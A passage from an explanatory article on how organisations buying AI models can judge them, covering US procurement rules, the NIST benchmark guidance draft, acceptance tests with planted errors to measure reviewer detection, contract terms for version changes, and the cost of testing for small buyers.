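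Seven days could still be too late, because an office that produces 5,000 reports a year would produce nearly 100 in that time. The clause might also not cover the change that matters most here. If a new version made fewer errors but they were harder to catch, a contractor could reasonably see it as an improvement and report nothing.

| | Status in late 2026 | Testing on the buyer's own tasks | Information about errors | Monitoring after purchase |
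|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-22 | In force | Required where practicable | No breakdown by type or severity required | Contracts must allow it |
| OMB M-26-04 | In force until December 2027 | Not required | Agencies may request scores for bias, honesty and accuracy | Users can report bad outputs |
| GSA clause | In force as policy | Government may run its own assessments | Assessments can cover bias, truthfulness and safety | Vendor must report harmful changes |
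| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary guidance, published as a draft | Test should fit its intended use | Evaluators should consider publishing results for each item | Covers benchmark testing only |

NIST published the draft in the last row, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026. It is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, but it is also meant to inform purchasing decisions. According to Smith, the draft advises evaluators to record what each benchmark measures, and whether it tests the ability they care about or only something related to it. It also advises them to report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test. Automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers and less well where a person is part of the process, so a buyer whose staff check every output needs more than a benchmark.

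*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers including Rabanser and Kapoor, asks NIST to add more about errors, including repeated runs, worst-case results and the distribution of severity. It also suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. That depends on the person catching the agent's errors, though. Model B is 95% accurate and has a reviewer, but its errors still cost 14 times as much as Model C's.

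Other official guidance leaves much of the decision to buyers. The July 2026 guide from the international measurement network, NAAIMES (2026), doesn't cover how to interpret results or build an evaluation. In August, NIST addressed how to build one in another draft, AI 200-2. ANSI (2026), the US standards organisation, describes this draft as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

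### Running an acceptance test

Public scores are good enough for a shortlist, since they can rule out models far behind the leaders. But the buyer shouldn't set the cutoff too close to the top score. A rule that excluded models more than two points below the best would have eliminated Model C.

The buyer then collects tasks from its own past work for which it has reliable records, and does not show them to the vendors. It should include some of the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm, even if they are rare. Each model has to run in the version the buyer would get, with the settings, documents and tools it would have in use. Running each task several times shows whether a failure is a consistent weakness on that task or a random error that could occur on any task.

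The people who will check the model's work after the purchase should also check it during the test, in the time they will normally have. Someone with access to the original records then regrades every output, including those the reviewers accepted, and marks each error by severity. These steps give the error rate, detection rate and false alarm rate needed for the cost formula.

A good model may make too few errors for the buyer to measure how well reviewers detect them. The buyer can instead plant errors in correct outputs, for example by dropping a region from a sales total or changing a unit. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%.

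Planted errors can be easier to find than a model's own, so the buyer should also compare them with any real errors found. People will probably look harder if they know they are being tested. Mixing planted errors into ordinary work avoids this, as long as someone keeps a list of them and removes them before anyone uses the results.

Before seeing any results, the buyer should set limits that a high average score cannot offset, such as no missed errors in drug doses. It can then use the cost formula to choose among the models that pass. In Ontario, such a limit on invented patient information would have excluded nine of the 20 scribes, or made their vendors fix them first.

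The contract should name the version that passed and require the supplier to give notice before changing it. The notice period should be long enough to test the new version, and the buyer should have the right to keep using the old one meanwhile, though the supplier may eventually withdraw it. A retest should repeat some of the original tasks, to show which results have changed, and add new ones that neither the supplier nor the reviewers have seen. The buyer should also retest if it changes its own instructions to the model or changes who does the checking.

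### Whether small buyers can afford it

Suppose a buyer tests all three models in the example on 200 tasks each. If reviewing and regrading each output takes half an hour and costs €60 an hour, the test costs €18,000. A and B have the same public score, and a buyer who picked between them at random would lose an average of about €17 per task compared with picking A. The test would pay for itself after roughly 1,040 tasks. A firm with 10,000 tasks a year should probably run it, but a firm with 100 would do better to choose by public scores and spend its time checking the outputs that could do most harm.

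A small test will also be noisy. In 200 tasks, reviewers would miss on average about one of A's errors, eight of B's and 0.4 of C's. A would come out ahead of B about 99% of the time, but C would come out ahead of A only about half the time. The test can therefore reliably rule out B, the worst choice, but can't reliably identify C as the best. Failing to identify C matters less, because choosing A instead of C costs €2,670 per 1,000 tasks, while choosing B instead of A costs €34,650.

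A public index has much less random error than a small private test, but it may not reflect accuracy on the buyer's own tasks. A score of 90% on a private test of 100 tasks has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If public scores typically differ from accuracy on the buyer's tasks by 5 points, the private test is the better guide. Combining the two scores is better still, and in this example the private result should get about 74% of the weight if the two errors are independent. Neither score measures how many errors the reviewers would catch, so the buyer has to measure that separately.

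Small buyers can also share the cost of testing. GSA's USAi platform lets federal agencies test AI tools without building their own facilities. Bordoloi (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, with plans to add 16 more by the end of the year. According to MeriTalk, NIST's AI centre will choose and interpret benchmarks for the platform and run hands-on tests under an agreement with GSA. Professional associations could do something similar for law firms or clinics.

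When buyers rely on shared testing, they all inherit the tester's mistakes. A central agency evaluated AI scribes for Ontario's doctors and approved systems that had failed its own simple test. A shared test also can't cover every local detail, such as an office's use of decimal commas. Even a small buyer that relies on one can run twenty of its own past tasks through the chosen model and compare the results with its records. Twenty tasks are too few to show that serious errors are rare, but they have about an 88% chance of revealing a fault that affects one task in ten.
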